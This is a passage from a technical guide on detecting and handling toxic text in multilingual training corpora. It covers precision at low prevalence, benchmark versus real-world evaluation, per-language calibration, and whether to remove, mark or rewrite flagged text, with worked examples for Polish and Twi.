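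The final stage would be the easiest to repair. The classifier for each language is small, and a similar one in OmniTOX took only minutes to train once the embeddings were available. A Polish team could label about a thousand passages from modern Polish web pages, including local allusions and insults, and train a replacement. If the team had kept the document embeddings, it could rescore the whole Polish part of the corpus without rerunning the encoder.

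## How to set the threshold and test the filter on realistic text

Even if a filter does well on a benchmark, most of the text it removes from a web corpus can be harmless. People who build benchmarks search for toxic examples, so their test sets contain a much higher share of toxic text than a web corpus does, and a filter's precision falls as toxic text gets rarer. A team that picks its threshold on a benchmark will therefore tend to set it too low.

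### Precision when toxic text is rare

Precision follows from three numbers: the prevalence of toxic text (p), the filter's recall (r) and its false positive rate (f). In a corpus of N sentences, the filter flags N × p × r toxic sentences and N × (1 − p) × f harmless ones. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this to a million sentences, 1% of them toxic. It uses the recall and false positive rates that *No Language Left Behind* measured for its word lists on Wikipedia comments, 13.8% of which were toxic.

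| List and rule | Toxic sentences found (of 10,000) | Harmless sentences flagged | Precision at 1% | Precision in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one item | 7,140 | 65,340 | 10% | 63% |
| English, two items | 1,970 | 3,960 | 33% | 88% |
| Mean of other languages, one item | 2,280 | 25,740 | 8% | 56% |

Both precision columns use the same lists and rules and differ only in the mix of text. That difference turns a list that is usually right into one that is wrong nine times out of ten. If 0.1% of the sentences were toxic, the English one-item rule would have a precision of about 1%.

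Rearranging the formula shows that for half of any filter's flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1%, its recall must be 99 times its false positive rate. The English list's recall is 11 times its false positive rate at a threshold of one item and 49 times at a threshold of two. A classifier with 70% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.7%, which few benchmarks are large enough to measure well.

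Low prevalence also reduces the precision of language models used as filters. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when given extra context, flagged 79.1% of toxic comments and 21.2% of harmless ones. If only 1% of comments were toxic, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. GPT-4.1 did much better, with 94% precision and 58.2% recall, but the published figures imply that about half of the test comments were toxic. At 1% prevalence, its precision would drop to roughly 14%.

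### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate, so a team can usually improve precision by accepting more misses. It cannot choose the right threshold from the scores alone. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective API's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Many researchers then used cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting them.

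Suppose such scores were exact probabilities for the balanced dataset. In a corpus where 1% of the text is toxic, the odds at each score would be 99 times lower. A score of 0.7 would then mean about a 2% chance that the text is toxic, a score of 0.9 about 8%, and a score of 0.99 50%. Real scores aren't exact probabilities, so a team has to find its threshold by having people read text from its own corpus.

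Sometimes no threshold works because the classifier was built to detect something else. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility was at most 0.33, whatever the threshold.

### One day of Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how far benchmark results apply to ordinary text. They drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets, excluding retweets, from nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. Eight samples cover languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The other four cover Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States, where people tweet mostly in English. Three annotators per sample labelled all 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral.

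On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The researchers tested publicly available classifiers, two small language models and Perspective's score for attacks on identity. Their measure was average precision. To calculate it, lower the threshold until it takes in one more hateful text, note the precision, repeat for every hateful text, and take the mean. Across all models and samples, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table shows Perspective's results for some of the samples:

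| Sample | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| India | 61.9% | – | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | – | 8.6% |

A lot of this drop is the prevalence effect again. A program that scores texts at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence, which is about 0.7% for the tweets and 69.7% for *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022). So 87.2% on HateCheck is not far above guessing, while 9.4% on the tweets is about 13 times better than guessing. The comparison doesn't prove that the models rank tweets worse than test sentences, but it does show how they would perform on real text, which is what matters for a filter. The best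 model could not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time in any of the twelve samples.

Tonneau and colleagues found several reasons for the errors. Offensive tweets that attacked no group made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Such tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. These errors matter less to a team that also wants to remove profanity and insults, so *HateDay* probably understates how useful these models are as general toxicity filters. High-scoring neutral tweets are a bigger concern. Many quoted someone else's hateful remark, and others were replies that nobody could judge without the earlier tweets.

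Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the misses in ten of the twelve samples. This is partly because *HateDay* counts political groups as possible targets of hate, and attacks on them make up 66% of its hateful German tweets. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves political groups out of its definition, so a classifier trained on a similar definition would miss these attacks by design.

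The researchers also compared the targets in academic datasets with the targets of the hateful tweets. Detection was better where the two matched (correlation 0.76), but performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. Twelve samples are too few to establish a cause, but the result suggests that a team should find out whom people attack in a language before paying for more labels.

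*HateDay* also reports results for cut-offs that flag a fixed share of tweets. Flagging the top 1% caught only 20–40% of the hate in most samples. Flagging the top 10% caught 70–90% in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. In a sample with average prevalence, that means precision of 14–28% for the 1% cut-off and about 5–6% for the 10% cut-off.

These results are limited to one platform and one day of tweets, and the Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets. The researchers chose their models in August 2024, and the two language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, were small, with 8 billion parameters each. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but the share of hateful tweets in the data would be the same.

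### Functional tests

Testing on random text measures how often a filter fails, but a few dozen toxic examples seldom reveal why. Functional tests use sentences written to expose particular weaknesses, many of them in matched pairs that differ in one feature. For example, a classifier that flags both "I hate immigrants" and "I don't hate immigrants" is ignoring the negation. Replacing "immigrants" with "women" tests whether the classifier detects hate against both groups equally well.

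*Multilingual HateCheck* has 36,582 such cases in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the cases from an English original instead of translating them literally. Each language has 25 to 27 tests and seven target groups. The groups vary with the culture, so lower-caste people, for example, are a target group only in the Hindi tests.

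Röttger and colleagues tried the tests on a multilingual classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. On ordinary test sets in those languages, it had F1 scores of 85, 76 and 73. The functional tests exposed problems that these scores had hidden. The table gives the percentage of cases that it classified correctly:

| Test | Correct answer | Arabic | Hindi | Italian | Mandarin | Polish |
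|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation | Hateful | 93 | 83 | 95 | 98 | 88 |
| Implicit insult to a group | Hateful | 75 | 85 | 62 | 52 | 56 |
| Negated hateful statement | Not hateful | 18 | 10 | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Positive statement about a group | Not hateful | 48 | 40 | 81 | 76 | 74 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | Not hateful | 10 | 17 | 38 | 44 | 61 |

The Hindi column shows why the harmless cases matter. The classifier flagged 85% of implicitly hateful sentences in Hindi, more than in any other language. It also flagged 60% of positive statements about the same kinds of groups, so it was probably reacting to the group names. A test with only hateful sentences would have wrongly ranked Hindi as the classifier's strongest language.

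The suite provides little evidence about how well a filter handles implicit content. Only one test covers it, and none of the harmless tests is a direct counterpart to that one. The sentences average 8.5 words and have no surrounding conversation, so they cannot test a hint that depends on an earlier remark. The choice of tests also draws on interviews with campaigners in Britain, the United States and Germany. Röttger and colleagues say that the suite finds weaknesses and does not establish strengths. A filter that fails the implicit test will almost certainly miss implicit hate on the web, but a pass is only weak evidence that it would catch it.

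*HateCheckHIn* (2022) adapted 28 tests from the English HateCheck for Hindi and added six for multilingual content. Every model tested did very poorly on the multilingual cases. A team can also write its own pairs of sentences to test allusions. For example, the Persian tweet that asks the clerics what colour of rope they would like becomes harmless if "rope" is changed to "carpet". A classifier that gives both versions the same score has not picked up the reference to hanging. A few dozen such pairs per language, written by people who know the local history, would test culture-specific offence more directly than any published suite described here.

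### A separate threshold for each language

The classifier in *Multilingual HateCheck* flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish and Polish. A single threshold for all four would therefore be too low for Hindi and Arabic and too high for Spanish and Polish.

*Omnilingual MT* describes a correction for this problem in OmniTOX, the classifier built on multilingual embeddings. Its developers ran it over BOUQuET, a collection of harmless sentences that professionals wrote and translated into many languages. They converted each score s to a logit, log(s / (1 − s)), which spreads out scores close to 0 and 1. For each language, they calculated the mean logit of the harmless sentences and subtracted it from the logit of every new text:

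corrected logit = logit of the text − mean logit of harmless text in that language

Suppose that harmless sentences have an average logit of −5 in one language and −3 in another. A text with a score of 0.12 has a logit of about −2. That is 3 above the average in the first language but only 1 above it in the second, so the same score is much more suspicious in the first.

To find toxicity that a translation system had added, the developers compared the corrected logits of each source sentence and its translation. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences for harmless sentences, so about 5% of harmless translations exceed it. Where they could, they set a separate threshold for each language pair. They also required the translation to score above 0.20, to avoid flagging tiny changes between very low scores.

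A corpus builder could apply the idea to single texts, but would need a lower false positive rate and more harmless texts. A rate of 5% is far too high when toxic sentences are rare. If 1% of a million sentences were toxic, it would produce 49,500 wrong flags, and even a classifier that caught every toxic sentence would have a precision of only 17%. At a rate of 0.5%, a classifier with 60% recall would have a precision of 55%. But that rate requires a threshold at the 99.5th percentile, which takes thousands of harmless texts to set, because with 1,000 it would depend on the top five scores.

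The harmless texts should also resemble the corpus. A set of professionally written sentences includes few angry arguments, court reports or medical pages, which tend to score higher. A threshold that flags 0.5% of those sentences may flag several times that share of harmless web pages.

Unlike the fixed 5% cut in *Apertus*, a threshold based on harmless text removes more from a dirty corpus than from a clean one.

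Calibration subtracts the same number from every logit in a language, so it does not change how the classifier ranks texts or its AUC. In the language where OmniTOX has an AUC of 0.66, a calibrated threshold would limit wrong flags but still miss most toxic text. Calibration also requires harmless text in the language. BOUQuET covered 207 languages when the developers ran this test, and they used raw scores for the rest.

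### The German Commons and a scale that stops at 3

Misreading a classifier's scale can make a corpus look clean. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) present 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, much of it from old newspapers and books. To check for toxicity, they ran Celadon, the small classifier trained on Llama's labels, on a sample of 385,467 paragraphs, with up to 10,000 from each source. They describe Celadon as scoring five categories from 0 to 7, with 0 to 3 counting as non-toxic. No paragraph scored above 3 in any category, and they concluded that the corpus contains only minimal amounts of harmful text.

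Arnett and colleagues built Celadon to score each of five categories from 0 to 3, and the higher cut-offs in their paper apply to the sum of the five scores. Because no paragraph can score above 3 in a single category, the absence of such scores in the German text does not show whether the text is offensive.

In the same results table, about 1% of the sampled paragraphs scored 3 for race or origin, and about 1% scored 3 for violence. Each is roughly 3,900 paragraphs, although the published figures are rounded. Another 4% scored 2 for race or origin, the grade for clearly expressed bias. Under Arnett and colleagues' rules, a single 3 makes a text at least mildly toxic.

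It would be just as wrong to conclude that 1% of the German Commons is racist. The sample gives a small source the same weight as a huge newspaper archive, so its percentages don't describe the whole corpus. We also don't know how many of the 3s are correct. If few paragraphs are actually racist, misjudging even a small share of the harmless ones could produce most of the 3s. A German speaker could estimate the share of correct 3s fairly well by reading 300 of the paragraphs that received that score.

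A team can catch this kind of error before running a classifier over a corpus by testing it on a few passages that any reader would call extremely toxic. If they all score 3, then 3 is probably the top of the scale.

### A test plan for each language

*HateDay* shows how much work it takes to test on a purely random sample. Three people each read 20,000 tweets per sample, and some samples still had too few hateful tweets. With 31 toxic texts, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

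A cheaper method is to divide the corpus into bands by score and draw a random sample from each, reading a larger share of the high-scoring bands. The team then scales the results back up to the size of each band. Here is an invented example for a corpus of a million documents:

| Score | Documents | Read | Toxic among those read | Estimated toxic in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5,000 | 300 | 150 | 2,500 |
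| 0.5 to 0.9 | 45,000 | 300 | 30 | 4,500 |
| Below 0.5 | 950,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 2,850 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter would have a precision of 50% and a recall of about 25%. At 0.5, precision would fall to 14% and recall would rise to about 71%. The recall estimates are uncertain because they depend on three documents in the lowest score band. Allowing for chance, recall at 0.5 could be between about 46% and 92%. If the choice of threshold depends on the recall estimate, the team should read more of the low-scoring text, where most implicit and culture-specific misses are likely to be.

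The full plan has six steps:

1. **Check the scale.** Run the classifier on a few obviously toxic and obviously harmless texts in the language.
2. **Sample the real corpus.** Draw from each score band at random, after the other cleaning steps, and record how many documents each band contains.
3. **Use native readers from the right places.** Have at least two people read each text without seeing its score. Costa-jussà and colleagues found almost no wrong flags in Spanish but a majority of wrong flags in simplified Chinese, so a good result in one language is no reason to skip another.
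4. **Record more than toxic or harmless.** Readers should note the target group, whether the offence is explicit or implicit, and whether it depends on local knowledge. They should also separate hate from general rudeness, and quoted hate from endorsed hate.
5. **Choose the threshold on half of the sample and measure it on the other half.** Otherwise the team will pick whichever threshold happened to do best and overestimate it.
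6. **Report results by group and by type of offence, with the counts.** A hundred toxic texts spread over seven groups leave about 14 for each, too few to compare recall. Matched pairs can fill the gap, but the team should report them separately because they contain far more hate than the corpus.

For steps 4 and 6, readers may also want to search for offence that the sample missed. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text search system for the Apertus training data. With a similar system, a native speaker could look up a local insult or coded phrase and see how much of it remains after filtering. These searches find only what the speaker thinks to look for, so they cannot replace the random sample.

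If the filter fails the test in one language, the team may not need a large new dataset. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) studied five languages other than English. They found that a small amount of labelled text in the target language was necessary for strong performance, but that each further batch helped much less. They also found that training on English first could replace some of this text. The team can use the texts from the test as training examples, but then needs a fresh sample to test the new classifier.

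## How to combine lists and labels, and what to do with flagged text

A flag is only a prediction that a text is toxic. The team must then decide whether to remove the text, mark it and leave it in, rewrite it or keep it unchanged. The choice matters most when the flag is wrong. If the team removes a harmless medical page, the model learns nothing from it, but a page with an unnecessary content warning stays in the corpus.

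### Removing toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tests the effect of removing flagged text, although its English models date from 2023 and have only 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers started from C4 without its original word filter. They removed documents above various Perspective scores, or any document with a word on the Shutterstock list, and trained a model on each version. They measured toxic output by prompting the models and counting the continuations that Perspective scored as highly toxic. To measure how well the models recognized toxic text, they trained them further on labelled examples from Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate, then tested them on other examples from the same datasets. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all of the text.

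| Documents removed from C4 | Documents kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word on the list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

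At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition fell by less than 2%. Question-answering performance also fell by 2.0% on average, though the researchers note that this may be due to the smaller amount of training text.

With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier reduced toxic output almost as much as the list did, while removing 14% of the documents instead of 21%. On another corpus, the Pile, the list reduced toxic output slightly more than the classifier did with a threshold of 0.5, but it removed 29% of the documents, compared with 19% for the classifier. However, Perspective also scored the output, which probably favours the models whose training text it had filtered.

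The experiment provides little evidence about implicit hate. Scores on ToxiGen barely changed, from 91.1 without filtering to 90.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and 90.7 with the list. But each model had just trained on similar ToxiGen statements, which may have hidden any difference. The paper also gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, so a half-point change is not meaningful. The models may also have generated more implicit hate than the figures show, because Perspective misses much of it.

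Quality filters, which kept only documents that resembled trusted sources, had the opposite effect and raised toxic output by 7–11%. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's results, so a team shouldn't exempt text from toxicity filtering just because it passed a quality filter.

### Removing only mismatched translations

*No Language Left Behind* deliberately left most toxic text in its training data. It argued that removing all of it would stop the model from translating toxic words correctly, even in harmless sentences. It focused instead on sentence pairs with an insult on only one side, which can teach a model to add insults. In a sample of its toxic matches, a large share came from these faulty pairs, usually because one side left out the offensive part.

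The filter counts how many distinct words from the list appear on each side of a translation pair, and drops the pair if one side has several more than the other. It keeps a pair with three insults on each side but drops one with three in Samoan and none in English. The team made an exception for machine translations of web pages because so much of that text was pornographic or toxic.

To test the filter, the team trained translation models with and without it and counted the toxic words that they added:

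| From English into | Training pairs, before and after | Added toxic items, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Samoan | 7.3 million → 3.8 million | 33 → 22 |
| Southern Sotho | 10.2 million → 6.2 million | 9 → 6 |
| Twi | 7.1 million → 2.9 million | 138 → 136 |
| Umbundu | 1.2 million → 0.8 million | 1 → 0 |
| Venetian | 8.1 million → 3.8 million | 14 → 22 |

The paper concludes that filtering tends to reduce added toxicity, but its evidence is weak. The total fell only from 195 to 186, and counts as small as those for Samoan and Venetian could change this much by chance. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the word list, because the team applied all its filters at once. The other filters removed duplicates, sentences in the wrong language and pairs that were unlikely to be translations of each other. They probably account for most of the lost pairs and for the improvement in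 translation quality, which occurred in nine of the ten directions tested.

The Twi result may come from an ambiguous list entry that matches a common word. If so, the model will still be counted as "adding toxicity" however clean its training data is. A Twi speaker could check this by reading the 136 matches.

This filter works only on paired text, but the reasoning behind it applies more widely. The team first decided what its model should be able to do, then removed only the text that would interfere with that.

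### Keeping some toxic text

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, partly to make it less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this later training works better if the model has already learned from some toxic text.

Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts internally. If each concept corresponds to a direction v of length 1, the entanglement of concept i is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

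entanglement of i = max over all j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A value near 1 means that two directions are almost the same, so suppressing one concept also disturbs the other. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a feature with little training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding data reduced its entanglement. By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text may entangle toxicity with something useful.

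The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open English model, on a constant amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share in steps from 0% to 25%. The table shows average toxicity on two sets of prompts, as scored by Perspective from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Training text | Later treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
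|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction to be respectful | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

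Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. DPO, the preference training method used here, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Without later treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With treatment, it was usually less toxic. The preference training result is the most persuasive, because developers commonly use that method and the loss hardly differed. Steering gave more mixed results. At a similar loss, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic on the ToxiGen prompts but slightly more toxic on the others. Steered toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan and rose beyond that.

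Results from one small English model and one extreme forum cannot settle whether to filter toxic text, although Li and colleagues say they have settled it. The results suggest that removing the last traces of toxicity isn't worth losing a lot of useful text, but they are a poor reason to keep toxic text in the training data of a model that people will use without further training.

The argument is also weaker for poorly resourced languages because it relies on later training working well. Dan and colleagues report that methods for reducing toxicity often work less well in these languages than in English. They also cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which models gave more unsafe answers to prompts in less-resourced languages. A multilingual model might therefore learn from toxic text in Twi, then receive later training that reduces toxic output mainly in English.

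*Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) tests filtering across languages, but on fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that a model learns from after its main training. Its filter removes examples that weaken a model's safety training. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data gave fewer harmful responses, and all four models improved on two multilingual comprehension tests after fine-tuning on one of the datasets. The removed examples need not be offensive, so the result doesn't show what happens when a team removes implicit or culture-specific offence from a training corpus.

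### Marking text

Developers can mark toxic text in the training data instead of removing it. Li and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, both from a 2023 paper by Prabhumoye and colleagues. One adds the Perspective score to each text, and the other adds a sentence before the text stating whether it is toxic. Users then begin their prompts with the mark for harmless text. On the ToxiGen prompts, toxicity was 22.0 and 19.0 with the two methods, compared with 41.4 for the untreated C4 model. On RealToxicityPrompts it was 28.3 and 30.1, little better than the untreated model's 31.2. Arnett and colleagues report that Google's large model PaLM 2 was also trained on text partly marked according to Perspective scores.

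Wrongly marking text as offensive does less harm than wrongly removing it, but the incorrect label stays in the corpus. If a classifier marks ordinary pages about gay people as toxic, a model trained on those pages may learn that the subject itself is toxic.

Arnett and colleagues proposed using written content warnings as longer marks in Common Corpus. A passage gets a warning if its five scores add up to between 4 and 6, or if its only score above zero is a 3. Llama 3.1 writes the warning, explaining on cultural, ethical, legal or moral grounds why the passage may be harmful. The researchers translated the instructions into each language so that Llama would not write the warnings in English. To avoid influencing the output, they left out which kind of bias the small classifier, Celadon, had found. Llama can instead write that the passage is harmless, and this note stays in the corpus.

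Llama thus rechecks the passages that Celadon flags, which should limit the damage from wrong flags. It cannot correct misses, because it never receives the passages that Celadon scored as harmless.

### Rewriting text

Arnett and colleagues have Llama rewrite passages with a total of 7 or more. They instruct it to remove the toxicity, stay close to the original style and wording, and list its changes. If a passage contains nothing but a hateful belief, Llama rewrites the whole passage to oppose that belief.

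Arnett and colleagues chose warnings and rewriting because old public-domain text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character. Rewriting works against preserving that character, since a 19th-century pamphlet demanding the expulsion of a minority could become a plea for tolerance, and a model trained on it would get a false picture of the period. A team that rewrites historical text should therefore say so in the text itself. The researchers tested Celadon but did not train a model on the treated corpus, so they have no evidence that warnings or rewriting make a model less toxic.

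A word list can help a model rewrite toxic text. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, asked models to rewrite toxic comments in 15 languages. In half of the tests, the prompt also named the listed words that a program had found in the comment. The researchers multiplied three automatic scores, for how well the rewrites removed toxicity, preserved meaning and read fluently, to get a joint score from 0 to 1. Naming the words raised GPT-4.1-mini's average joint score from 0.33 to 0.41.

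Despite that gain, GPT-4.1-mini's score for removing toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74 with the list. Its score for preserving meaning rose from 0.74 to 0.85, and its fluency score rose from 0.50 to 0.63. The model apparently changed less of each comment and left more toxicity behind. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, improved on all three scores.

Longer lists didn't necessarily help more. With 247 German entries, GPT-4.1-mini's joint score rose from 0.35 to 0.55, while with 15,600 Tatar entries it rose only from 0.13 to 0.17. El Attar and colleagues found that a few very common swear words accounted for most matches.

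They included only explicitly toxic comments and acknowledge that some remain toxic after the offensive words are removed. This is a serious problem for a training corpus, because if a rewriting model removes the slurs from a post that calls members of a minority criminals, the polite stereotype that remains is still harmful and a filter is more likely to miss it. Rewriting is therefore better suited to removing swearing from otherwise useful text than to fixing hateful text.

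### Perplexity filtering

A team can also look for pornography without a word list and without asking people to label individual pages. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained a small language model only on pages that OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, already tagged as adult. They then measured how well this model predicted other pages. Its perplexity on a text of N words is:

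perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(each word | the words before it))

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, and 1,000 if it gives every word a probability of 1 in 1,000. A page that resembles the adult pages should have low perplexity, so the filter flags pages below a threshold. This reverses a common quality filter, which uses a model trained on Wikipedia and removes pages with high perplexity.

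The researchers trained the model on 23,702 English pages and chose a threshold of 13.51. It reached an F1 of 99% on their test set and flagged about 1% of a gigabyte of OSCAR text in around 50 seconds. Classifiers trained on tweets had done well on other tweets but flagged 75–79% of the same kind of web text, far too much to be accurate.

The F1 of 99% is misleading, however. The filter caught all 28 pages already tagged as adult in a file that had supplied some of the training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had not. In the second file, it also flagged 1,225 untagged pages, and the paper reports no human check of how many were pornographic. A perplexity of 13.51 is very low for such a simple model, so the filter may mostly have recognised text it had nearly memorised. Jansen and colleagues suggest training on all the tagged pages and think the method could work for 35 languages in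 OSCAR, but they tested it only in English.

They also trained a classifier on adult web pages and harmless text from sources such as Wikipedia, subtitles and emails. It scored 91% on its test set but flagged 65% of OSCAR, probably because it had learned to tell web pages from other text. Harmless training examples should therefore come from the same kind of source as the toxic ones.

Perplexity filtering could plausibly work for pornographic spam, which repeats the same phrases, but it is a poor choice for implicit hate. The Persian question about the colour of a rope, for example, would look much like any other question.

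### A combined procedure

A short list and a classifier can cover some of each other's weaknesses. Dan and colleagues consider combinations of methods the most defensible approach, and recommend involving the communities concerned where norms differ between cultures. For a training corpus, the work could go as follows:

1. **Divide the word list.** Native speakers read about 50 matches for each entry. Entries that are nearly always toxic in this corpus go into a short list that can flag a page by itself. Ambiguous words go into a second file that only helps to find pages for people to read. Names of groups go into neither.
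2. **Run the short list.** Record which entry flagged each page, so that the team can reverse the decision if the entry turns out to be faulty.
3. **Run the classifier on everything else,** with a threshold chosen for that language on text from the corpus.
4. **Have native speakers read samples** of the pages that the list flagged, the pages that the classifier flagged, and the pages that neither flagged.
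5. **Use what they find.** Search the corpus for each new local insult or coded phrase. If nearly all of its uses are toxic, add it to the short list. If not, label both toxic and harmless uses as training examples for the classifier.
6. **Repeat with fresh samples.** Otherwise the team will test its new entries on the same pages in which it found them.

The classifier will usually flag many of the pages that the short list flags. The list is still useful because a new entry takes effect immediately, without retraining, and because anyone can see why the list flagged a page.

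The team should choose what to do with a flagged page according to its content. These are reasonable defaults:

| Flagged text | What to do |
|---|---|
| Pornographic spam | Remove the page |
| Abusive comment under a news article | Remove the comment and keep the article |
| Page written mainly to demean a group, crudely or politely | Remove it, or mark it if the model needs to learn to recognise hate |
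| Court report or criticism that quotes hate | Keep it |
| Old book or newspaper with hateful passages | Keep it with a content warning |
| Useful page with some swearing | Keep it, or rewrite the swearing |
| Text that is offensive only in certain countries | Mark it with those countries |

### Polish and Twi as examples

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. The team has a million Polish web documents, of which 10,000 are toxic. It has cut its list to 150 reliable terms, with all their grammatical forms, and trained a classifier on modern Polish pages. The classifier catches half of the toxic documents that the list missed and wrongly flags 0.3% of the harmless ones.

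| Stage | Flagged | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Classifier, on the remaining documents | 7,070 | 4,100 | 2,970 |
| Total | 9,070 | 5,900 | 3,170 |

Together they have a recall of 59% and a precision of 65%. The team can remove every flagged document, since the 3,170 harmless ones among them are only about 0.3% of the corpus. It should first check that these losses don't fall mainly on one group or dialect.

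Readers then look at documents just below the threshold and notice a mocking nickname for a minority. It appears in 400 documents, including 250 that neither the list nor the classifier has flagged. The readers check 50 of those 250 and find 47 toxic, so the team adds the nickname to the short list. This should catch about 235 more toxic documents and raise recall to 61%. The readers also notice an insult that is also an everyday word. Only 5 of the 50 uses they read are hostile, so the team leaves the word off the list and trains the classifier on those 50 examples instead.

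Twi, spoken in Ghana, has far less text. Suppose the team has 50,000 documents, 500 of them toxic, and no classifier tested on Twi web pages. Twi speakers check the Toxicity-200 list, remove ambiguous entries and add local phrases. The resulting list has 40 entries and flags 120 documents, of which 96 are toxic.

At this size, people can read every flagged document. They can also use an untested multilingual classifier to rank the other documents and read the 500 with the highest scores. If 60 of those are toxic, the team will have found 156 of the 500 toxic documents in the corpus, or 31%, after reading 620. One reader would need about 21 hours at two minutes per document. Removing all 500 high-scoring documents without reading them would also remove 440 harmless ones, nearly 1% of an already small corpus.

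The 620 documents can then help to train a Twi classifier. The *AfriHate* tweets described earlier would add many toxic examples but only 180 neutral ones. If the team balanced these with only harmless web pages, the classifier might learn to flag anything that looks like a tweet. The team would also need harmless tweets and more toxic web pages.

### When a list alone is defensible

A team can reasonably rely on a list alone to remove pornographic spam, whose vocabulary is repetitive, as the ROOTS developers did. A list alone is also defensible as a temporary measure in a language with no tested classifier, provided that native speakers have checked its matches in the corpus. In that case, the team should either have people read the flagged text before removing it or keep the text and mark it as flagged.

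In both cases, the team should still test whether the list works at all, since the Mandarin and Urdu lists in *MuTox* caught no toxic clips. If a list is the only filter, the team should publish the list with its measured recall and state that it has not screened the corpus for implicit hate.
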